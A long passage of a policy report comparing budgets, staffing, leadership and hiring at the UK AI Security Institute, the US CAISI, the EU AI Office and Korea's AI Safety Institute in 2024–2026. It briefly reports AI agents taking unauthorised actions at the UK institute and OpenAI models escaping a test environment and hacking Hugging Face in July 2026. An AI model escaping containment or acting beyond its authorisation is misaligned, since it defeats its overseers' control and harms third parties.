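The institute has £66 million per financial year, according to its "About" page, about a third more than the £50 million CSIS reported for 2024. In the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, the government pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the legal news service Out-Law News. At £66 million a year, this would last just over three and a half years. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million, without giving a period or explaining the figure. That is close to the sum of the Taskforce's original £100 million and the £240 million pledge.

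Salaries for technical staff take up a small part of the budget. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, and the government paid about another 29% into their pensions, the cost would be just under £19 million a year, less than a third of the budget. The real cost must be lower because most people earn less than the maximum.

So the institute could probably afford many more technical staff at its current salaries. The rest of the money has other uses, including policy and operations staff, testing and research grants. Even so, a shortage of people willing to accept those salaries is more likely to limit the size of the technical team than a lack of money.

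On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The announcement does not specify over what period the money will be spent or how many new posts it will fund. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%. After the July incident, the institute might want to use the money to test more models or build safer test systems, which it could do without hiring many people.

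The same package could make recruitment harder. It includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for AI cyber defence. All three will need people who understand both AI and either biology or security, who are already among the hardest for the institute to find. Public employers may end up competing with each other for these specialists, though having more such employers could also persuade more specialists that they can have a career in government.

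### The reorganisation of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). He abolished DSIT and divided its work among three parts of government. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government's web page for the AI Security Institute now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office.

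The move puts the institute closer to the prime minister, where its founders wanted it. But Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop (2026) argues that the department had only just recovered from being set up. She adds that such changes involve installing new computer systems and aligning civil servants' salaries, reduce productivity, and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

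Dunlop was writing about the whole department, and much of her case concerns science policy and digital services, but her point about salaries could matter to the institute. The institute has been able to pay more than the civil service usually does, and the Commission granted its hiring exemptions through DSIT. A new host body might keep both arrangements, but it would have to decide to. Many months of doubt about what the institute may offer would make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff.

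The institute's leadership changed at the same time. Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the spring. The June advert was for a permanent director who would handle policy, national security and operations, as the equal of a chief research officer in charge of the science. By early September Henry de Zoete was director, and in November the institute named him and Nate Burnikell as its directors.

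Leung gave up her full-time roles as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute kept her advice but lost the person who had connected its technical work directly to Downing Street. This is a weakness of building an organisation around a few exceptional people, because an institute with a hundred technical staff can cope with losing one engineer much more easily than losing someone who held two of the most important jobs.

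The institute showed signs of strain that summer. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a meeting the committee had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). During those weeks the institute was dealing with a new prime minister, the loss of its host department and the aftermath of its agents' unauthorised actions. These events don't excuse the delay, and Byrne's letter doesn't establish its cause, but an institute with 200 staff can still have only a few people senior enough to answer to Parliament.

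On 29 November the two directors wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passage he read, the directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, though how far it will go is highly uncertain. If development keeps accelerating, the institute's technical team, which took three years to recruit, will have less time to test each model.

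## The United States: a small team inside a standards agency

The American institute started alongside the British one but has stayed far smaller. It had around a dozen staff in October 2024, and its regular funding has remained at about $10 million a year. The UK institute has the money to hire more technical staff than it can easily find, but the American one has also lacked the money to create posts. NIST's budget documents don't list the institute's headcount separately, so its current size can only be estimated.

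### A new team in a shrinking agency

NIST paid for the institute out of its own research budget, which Congress cut from $890 million to $857 million for fiscal year 2024. NIST then moved up to $10 million of that to the institute, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024). In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress that the cuts had already led to a hiring freeze and the loss of students and postdoctoral researchers in other fields. She warned that the institute would struggle without more money (*House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies*, Axios, 2024).

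The Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, filled the senior posts first. It named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024, and added five more leaders that April. Paul Christiano, the best-known technical recruit, became head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

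Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also started a project to test companies' models independently, which became the non-profit METR. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the other appointments, which covered strategy, operations, international work and relations with civil society. If all seven leaders were still there in October, they made up more than half of the dozen or so staff. That left very few people to build and run tests, though the institute tested a model jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024.

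### Staff cuts, a new name and three leaders in a year

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and froze federal civilian hiring. Kelly left in February. That month the administration began dismissing federal employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year or two in a post. The institute was about a year old, so most of its employees were probably still on probation.

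NIST's main research account paid for 2,490 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2023 and 2,218 in 2025, a fall of 11%. Authorised posts, filled or not, then dropped from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Every research area lost posts except AI, which went from 81 to 93, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. These AI posts include researchers outside the institute, so the institute could have lost people while the total grew. Still, the administration was plainly not trying to get rid of NIST's AI work.

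In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the 2024 plans had also covered bias and the labelling of AI-generated content, while the new centre was to assess Chinese models, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

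The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan then gave the centre 17 tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, points out that the plan's recommendations are not legally binding. The October 2026 name change seems to have altered less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists similar work, with "SI" in place of "AI".

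The centre has had little stable leadership in 2026. In April the administration appointed a director and dismissed him within days (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping that job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He was still acting head when the Associated Press wrote about the centre in November.

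Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. An official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

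Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, or that the White House could soften them to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but three senior people are a large part of such a small team, and if they spend their time advising the White House, someone else has to supervise the tests.

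The centre also stopped publishing for a time. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that officials had ordered it to stop releasing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The Associated Press reported in November that it had still not resumed, but by early December NIST listed new work under the centre's latest name, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Even a temporary ban could make recruitment harder, because many researchers need publications to get their next job.

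### Two requests for more staff

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have asked Congress to enlarge the team. In March 2024, NIST requested another $47.7 million and 44 more posts for the institute and related AI work in fiscal year 2025. It already had $35 million and 28 posts for this work, so the request would have brought the totals to $82.7 million and 72 posts. NIST counted the new posts as 33 full-time equivalents because it expected them to be empty for a quarter of the first year on average (NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024)).

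Congress did not provide the increase. In March 2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly carries over the previous year's funding (Public Knowledge (2025)). NIST reported that its research budget stayed at $857 million. The institute received $10 million, the same as in 2024, and another $10 million in 2026. The 2026 amount was less than a fifth of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI research that year (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

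The Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027 is smaller but concentrates on the centre. It would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. In their June 2026 presentation, *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put the total at $28 million, probably because they measured the increase from the 2026 budget before adjusting it for inflation.

| | 2025 request | 2027 request |
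|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the institute and related AI work at NIST | the centre |
| Additional money | $47.7 million | $16.1 million |
| New posts | 44 | 34 |
| Full-time equivalents in the first year | 33 | 25 |
| Pay and benefits | $5.7 million (12%) | $5.1 million (32%) |
| Research contracts and grants | $27.5 million (58%) | $3.8 million (24%) |
| Social scientists among the new posts | 10 | none |
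| Outcome | Congress did not fund the increase | Congress had not decided by mid-June 2026 |

The second request is for a third as much money as the first but more than three-quarters as many posts. NIST would have spent most of the first on outside research, and would use more of the second to employ its own staff. About 29 of the 34 new posts are technical, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation specialists and two senior experts in cyber offence. Two more are called "member of technical staff", a title AI companies use for their researchers and engineers. This looks much more like a plan for a testing team than the 2025 request did, partly because that request also covered NIST's broader research.

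NIST expects the expansion to double the centre's published evaluations in 2027, from four to eight. Four more evaluations would be a modest increase for 34 posts, but NIST would also use the new staff for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and much of the centre's work may never be published.

Members of Congress have proposed larger sums. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment proposing that figure because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years (Tech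 Jack Solutions, 2026).

A law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish or redesign the centre. It wouldn't guarantee funding, because Congress can authorise one sum and provide much less in the annual budget. The published figures for both proposals cover funding, not staff numbers, so NIST's request for 34 posts remains the only specific hiring plan.

IFP estimated that, to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan, the centre would need at least $26 million a year, close to the administration's request, or $84 million a year to be fully equipped. About $52 million of the $84 million covers the four main areas of work. At IFP's assumed cost of $350,000 per person, that would pay for roughly 150 people, more than the "over 100" technical staff at the UK institute. IFP based its estimate partly on British staffing levels, so the UK comparison is not independent evidence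 that this is the right size.

### How many people work there now?

NIST reports posts for its AI work as a whole, and the 93 posts in 2026 include many people outside the centre. The only dated count of the American team, around a dozen, is from October 2024. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny" in November 2026 and mentioned departures, but gave no number.

The budget allows a rough estimate of the centre's staff numbers. In its 2027 request, NIST puts pay and benefits for 25 full-time equivalents at $5.1 million, or about $203,000 each. The $5.1 million is roughly a third of the requested increase. If the centre spends the same share of its existing $11 million on staff, it can employ about 17 people full time. Dividing the whole $11 million by IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, which includes overheads, gives 31 people.

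The centre therefore probably had between 15 and 30 full-time equivalents in 2026. It also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. If that money paid for staff too, the upper end would be closer to 40. People on loan from other organisations could add to the headcount without appearing in the budget. Vacancies reduce the total. In 2025, NIST's 81 AI posts produced only 67 full-time equivalents of work.

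If the estimate is about right, the 34 posts in the 2027 request would at least double the team. The loan was due to end in September 2026, so without the increase the centre would have about a third less to spend than the year before.

### Ways to hire specialists

An American agency normally fills a post through open competition. It advertises the job, ranks the applicants and gives preference to military veterans. Several other routes can be faster or more flexible, but each has limits.

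- **Direct hire** lets an agency skip the ranking and the veterans' preference. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, must first have found a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency still has to advertise the post, and the route does nothing to raise the salary.
- **Excepted service** appointments fall outside the normal competition and can be for a fixed period. IFP suggests this route for senior researchers because it can also allow pay above the usual ceiling. The drawback is that people hired this way usually have to compete again if they want a permanent civil service job.
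- **Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act** bring in staff from universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits. A loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it to four. Companies can't take part, so an engineer at OpenAI or Google would have to resign to join the centre.
- **Details** are loans from other federal agencies, sometimes without charge. They are useful for a chemist or an intelligence analyst but depend on the other agency being willing to do without that person.

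NIST can also take guest researchers, who work with its staff but remain employees of another organisation. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, mentions this option alongside federal jobs and collaborations with non-profits. The centre was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and measurement specialists for its offices in Washington and San Francisco. The page does not state the number of vacancies.

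The loan scheme excludes the employers with the most experience with very large models. It suits academics better because they can return to a secure post. Rob Reich, one of the institute's first senior advisers, came on leave from Stanford University, although the Commerce Department did not specify the legal arrangement.

Asked about the centre's resources at a House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios said that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He said that evaluation experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. People may be more willing to accept lower pay in a temporary post, but the centre then has to keep replacing them, and each replacement may need months to learn its tests. A team of 20 whose members each stay for two years would have to hire ten people a year to remain the same size.

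### Can other agencies make up for a small team?

Applicants might hesitate because, since early 2025, the centre has changed its name twice, lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing for part of a year. Its budget also has to be renewed every year, which makes it risky to create permanent posts. There are no public figures on applications or refusals to show how many people this has put off. Kratsios blamed pay, not politics, but as a member of the administration he had little reason to blame politics.

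The yearly budget probably deters recruits less than the upheaval in the centre's leadership. The centre's regular funding continued after the change of president, and both administrations asked for more. Someone planning to stay for two years can accept a flat budget, but a change of director or a ban on publishing could ruin their whole time there.

Supporters of a small team can point to expertise elsewhere in the US government. The centre coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. NIST (2026) describes bringing these agencies together as part of the centre's role in national security tests. IFP expects the centre to share the development of chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments, which reduces the number of specialists it needs. Sharing the work makes sense for nuclear tests, because the necessary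 knowledge is secret and the Department of Energy already employs the people who have it.

Machine-learning engineers are harder to borrow, because other agencies are short of them too. IFP calls such loans a piecemeal solution that would not be enough even for its minimum version of the centre. IFP has an interest in a larger budget, but its argument holds up, because a centre that borrows a biologist still needs an engineer.

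Cooperation also depends on who has access to the models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, but weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still could not use it, according to IFP. An agency without access could advise on cyberattacks but could not test the model itself.

Other agencies may also take over some of the work. Budd noted in his letter that an executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency. If these agencies build their own AI teams, the centre will have stronger partners but will have to compete with them for engineers.

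## The European Union: a planned safety unit of fifty

In October 2024, CSIS reported that the AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office was expected to have about 50 staff. In July 2026 it had 38, about a quarter fewer. The AI Office as a whole had 145. Most published plans cover the whole office, which includes many people who fund research or promote the use of AI, so it is hard to infer the safety unit's size from them.

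### A safety unit inside a regulator

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission formed it by reorganising an existing directorate in June 2024. Its staff are therefore Commission employees, and it must hire under the Commission's rules.

The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units in the office. Four mainly promote AI by funding research and robotics, coordinating innovation policy, and supporting uses of AI in healthcare and in areas like weather modelling. The other two handle most enforcement of the AI Act. The regulation and compliance unit (A.2) investigates companies and helps to impose penalties. The AI safety unit (A.3) evaluates models and looks for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A Commission official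 told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the compliance unit has 34 staff and the safety unit has 38. These 72 people make up half of the office.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), a guide on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the steps that can come before a fine. The AI Office asks the company for documents and its own test results. If these are inadequate, they begin a "structured dialogue" about the company's testing and safeguards. If that doesn't settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model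 from the EU market.

Researchers can't do all of the unit's work alone. If the UK institute finds that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, it can tell the developer and hope for a fix. The Commission can fine the developer, but it has to show which obligation the developer broke, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. A test result that would convince another researcher may not be enough, because the company's lawyers will ask how the Commission obtained it and whether the Act covers it.

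In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article which reported that it was unclear whether the European Commission could act, because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission needs a lawyer to work out whether the company broke the law, even if an engineer can reconstruct what the models did.

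Investigations also create a lot of ordinary casework. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can interview a company's employees. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Someone has to read these submissions, organise the evidence and track legal deadlines. The people who do this would not count as technical staff, but without them the researchers would have to do it.

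### The whole office: from 60 staff to 145

The Commission first planned a smaller office. In February 2024 it told member states that the office would need about 100 people, 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 recruited from elsewhere, according to minutes seen by Euronews (2024). Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked for more details of the funding and for reassurance that the office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it did not expect any extra money in the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027.

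By May the planned total had risen to more than 140. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have this many staff when it began work on 16 June, but it was to start with 60 people who already worked for the Commission and hoped to recruit the other 80 by the end of 2025. The number of recruits was the same as in February, and the total had grown by 40 only because it now included more existing staff.

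Recruitment took about as long as the Commission had expected. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted around 85 staff in December 2024 (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). The office had 100 by May 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*) and more than 125 that autumn. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament that it had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

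| Date | Staff of the whole office | In post or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | planned: 20 transfers and 80 recruits | Euronews |
| June 2024 | 140 | planned for the end of 2025: 60 existing staff and 80 recruits | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| December 2024 | around 85 | in post | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | in post | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | in post, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
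| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | in post | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | in post | Soares |

The office therefore reached its original target at most about half a year late, and possibly on time, since there is no count from the turn of the year. It clearly missed its later target of adding another 35 people by the end of 2025. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but the office had 145 seven months after that date.

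Growth has also slowed. The office added five or six people a month between May and the autumn of 2025, but only about two a month over the following ten months or so. These rates are rough because some of the counts are rounded. The office's web page still gave "more than 125" after May 2026, when the true figure was probably closer to 140.

The Commission hired technical staff first. In two rounds, in March and July 2024, it recruited 27 "technology specialists", about a third of the 80 people it wanted. According to Voss, it did not publish its first call for legal and policy staff until December. This order made sense because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026 but needed technical advice much sooner, to help draw up a code of practice for them.

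### The safety unit: about 40 of an expected 50

The unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Other early recruits included Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two members of the AI Office left for the UK institute in 2025.

The four figures for the unit's size in 2026 differ slightly. Virkkunen gave "over 40". Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 on 28 July, and the Commission official gave 38 two days later. The New York Times reported about 40 in September. Departures, vacancies or staff on loan could easily explain these differences. The official's figure is the most useful because it is exact and comes with a date and a matching count for the compliance unit.

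With 38 people, the unit had 76% of the expected 50, or just over 80% on Virkkunen's figure. It had grown by an average of one or two people a month over about two years, and at that rate it would reach 50 in the spring of 2027. The shortfall does not mean the unit has missed a deadline, because CSIS's figure of 50 was unofficial and undated, and the Commission's published targets were for the whole office.

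Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means roughly 20 to 40 technical staff, compared with over 100 at the UK institute. The emphasis on cybersecurity is useful after the incidents of 2026, but the unit also has to cover biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and large-scale manipulation. If more than half of its technical staff were cyber specialists, each of the other risks might have only a few people working on it.

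### Two leadership posts that stayed empty

When the office opened in June 2024, it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. The French news service Contexte reported that Dragoș Tudorache, who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, would run the safety unit (Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024)), but he did not get the job. Days after that report, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) said both appointments were expected around the summer.

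The Commission took a year and a half to appoint a head of the safety unit. In December 2025 it chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the rules for general-purpose models had applied for more than four months.

The search for a scientific adviser took even longer, leaving the post empty for more than two years. The Commission first looked for someone already working for an EU institution, according to *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024). It found nobody suitable and opened the post to outsiders, who could apply in November and December 2024. It received dozens of applications but had not chosen anyone by May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency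 requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the post on 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began.

Abate studies verification and control, which includes proving mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits even when its behaviour is partly random. This work is close to the central problem of safety testing, but it is different from building very large models. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor in its computer science department. Neither announcement gives his working hours, and his post, like Yarin Gal's at the UK Taskforce, may not be full-time.

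In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations warned that the vacancies would hold back recruitment. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that scientists would be harder to attract without a well-qualified leader. They also thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist.

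They were right about the internal search. Their point about recruitment is harder to test. The safety unit attracted people from Google, Oxford and the UK institute while both posts were empty, so the vacancies didn't deter everyone. The unit did grow slowly, but the obstacles that delayed the senior appointments, such as the low pay and slow selection that Transformer described, would have delayed junior ones too. The vacancies probably harmed the work more than the hiring. The adviser, who was supposed to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, missed the whole period in which the Commission and its outside experts wrote the code of practice.

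The UK institute also chose a director from outside AI research, but it already had senior scientists to lead the technical work. At the Commission, a policy expert led the safety unit for more than seven months before the office had a chief scientist to advise it.

### The call for forty contract agents

The Commission's next expansion follows from amendments to the AI Act, which it proposed in November 2025 to make the AI Office responsible for many more products. Besides the models themselves, the office would supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

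In the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), officials estimated that the new work would take 53 full-time equivalents. They could find 15 by moving existing staff, including some with legal or IT skills, and the other 38 would be new.

The number 38 has since caused some confusion, partly because the safety unit also happened to have 38 staff. On 31 July 2026 McNeil reported that the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But Soares had explained the day before that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. As with the "more than 140" of 2024, part of the press had reported a plan as though the staff were about to start work.

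The recruitment call that closed on 8 September 2026 was almost certainly for the same posts. In it, the European Commission estimated that there would be about 40 openings for contract agents, who are employees on fixed-term contracts outside the permanent civil service, during 2027. It asked for four kinds of people:

- Technology specialists would build tests, evaluate models and help to investigate companies.
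- Legal officers need practical experience of audits, investigations or compliance work. They can have gained it at a regulator or by advising the companies that regulators supervise.
- Operations specialists would manage the office's dealings with AI companies, sort incoming messages and follow up on missed deadlines.
- Paralegals would do legal research, manage case files and help to gather evidence.

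The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Candidates who respond join a database, which the Commission searches when a post becomes available. Passing the test and an interview does not guarantee an offer. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. A machine-learning engineer who left a permanent job for one of these posts would give up a good deal of security.

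The Commission has not fixed how many posts each profile or unit will get. It will place people mainly in the compliance and safety units, according to their strengths and the office's needs at the time. The safety unit needs 12 more people to reach 50, which is less than a third of the 40 posts. If the two units split the posts in proportion to their present size, the safety unit would get about 21 and grow to 59. But the compliance unit could well get more than its proportional share, because supervising finished products involves a lot of legal and procedural work.

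The Commission's financial statement budgeted for the new staff from mid-2026, but the call offers posts only in 2027. The delay matters less for some of the new duties, because lawmakers have postponed important rules for high-risk AI systems. But since August 2026 the office has had to use its existing staff to enforce the rules on prohibited practices and on labelling AI-generated content in part of its new remit.

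### Does the EU need 200 people?

Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. Only about 30 people in the office were then working specifically on the AI Act. He wrote that lawmakers had been promised 80 additional staff for the Act a year earlier, but that the Commission seemed to have spread them across the office's work, including international coordination and AI for social good. He blamed the shortage for delays to guidance that companies were waiting for.

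Voss supported the figure of 200 with two comparisons. The UK institute seemed to have more than 150 staff, which he described as five times the EU's capacity, and seemed to have no law to enforce. The Commission had also promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Voss's comparison with Britain overstates the gap because it counts the UK institute's entire staff, including policy and operations, but only the 30 Europeans working on the Act. The UK institute had less than twice as many staff as the whole AI Office. The UK institute also does a great deal of original research, which a regulator may not need to match.

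The Digital Services Act is a better precedent, because the Commission enforces that law too. Its enforcement team was due to double from 100 people in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025, and already had 150 in January 2025, according to a question to the Commission from two members of Parliament who oppose the law's enforcement (Steger and Khan, 2025, *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*). So the Commission can build a large enforcement team quickly when it makes one a priority. That doesn't prove that AI needs the same number. Voss did not list the tasks that 200 people would do, and people who can test frontier models are probably harder to find than specialists in platform law.

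By July 2026 the two units had 72 people, which was 36% of the number Voss wanted and fewer than the 80 extra staff he said had been promised for the Act alone. If all 40 new contract agents join the two units and nobody leaves, the units will have 112 people.

The Commission's defence is that it has enough people for the work it already had. In the financial statement, from November 2025, officials described current staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". They wrote this before the Commission could fine model developers and before the incidents of 2026. They were requesting more staff, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the office was coping, though they could hardly have admitted that they were unable to enforce an existing law.

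Virkkunen gave a similar defence in 2026. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She answered with the staff numbers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT and its specialist cybersecurity unit. Virkkunen added that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. These are advantages, and the UK institute still lacks the legal power to require such access, but that power is of limited use without enough staff to examine the models.

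The number of staff the office needs depends on how many companies it tries to supervise closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She said only about 35 people work on enforcement, which roughly matches the size of either of the two units alone. Soares names eight large developers in connection with the code of practice, including Amazon and Meta. If the safety unit divided its 38 people evenly among them, each company would get fewer than five. That might be enough to read documents and check a company's own tests, but it is not enough to run demanding evaluations of all eight at once, because a single evaluation can need many different skills.

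Touzet's approach looks workable with the present staff, but broad supervision does not. Voss is therefore right that the two units are too small for all the work the law now gives them, even if 200 is more a political target than a calculated one. Money is not the main obstacle. The Commission budgeted about €100,000 a year for each additional contract agent or national expert, so the 128 people needed to bring the two units to 200 would cost roughly €13 million a year.

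A larger staff would not settle the political question of how hard to press AI companies. The New York Times reported that fears about European competitiveness, along with the shortages of staff and money, had slowed the Act's implementation. In the autumn of 2026 Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and criticised the Commission's working methods as too slow for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A small team can send questions, but the Commission will need far more of its staff if the answers lead to a formal investigation.

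## Korea: a planned minimum of thirty

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 with eight staff, all on loan from its host body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The government planned to expand it to about 30, and it had probably reached that size by January 2026. As at the EU's AI Office, though, the total is a poor guide to how many people test models. In September 2026 the institute's evaluation section had seven staff, one of whom worked on law and standards.

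### What ETRI gave the institute

ETRI is a large government-funded research organisation that works on computing and telecommunications. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that the institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Lee did not explain the choice in the remarks that Daum reported, but ETRI had practical advantages. It already had the posts, pay rules and administration that a new public body would have needed before it could employ anyone, as well as researchers it could transfer immediately. The institute opened only six months after the announcement.

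The location may also have helped recruitment. ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, well over 100 kilometres from Seoul, but the safety institute's offices are in Pangyo, just south of the city. Engineers already working in or near Seoul could join without moving.

Using ETRI also kept the institute's researchers off the civil service pay scale. In 2026 the science ministry tried to hire 26 AI specialists as fixed-term civil servants for a new unit that builds public services. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*, reported that only 11 candidates passed and four of those withdrew, leaving seven. The comparison is loose, because that unit needed experienced developers from industry, while ETRI could fill the institute's first posts with people it already employed. But a safety institute that had to recruit this way might have opened with very few staff.

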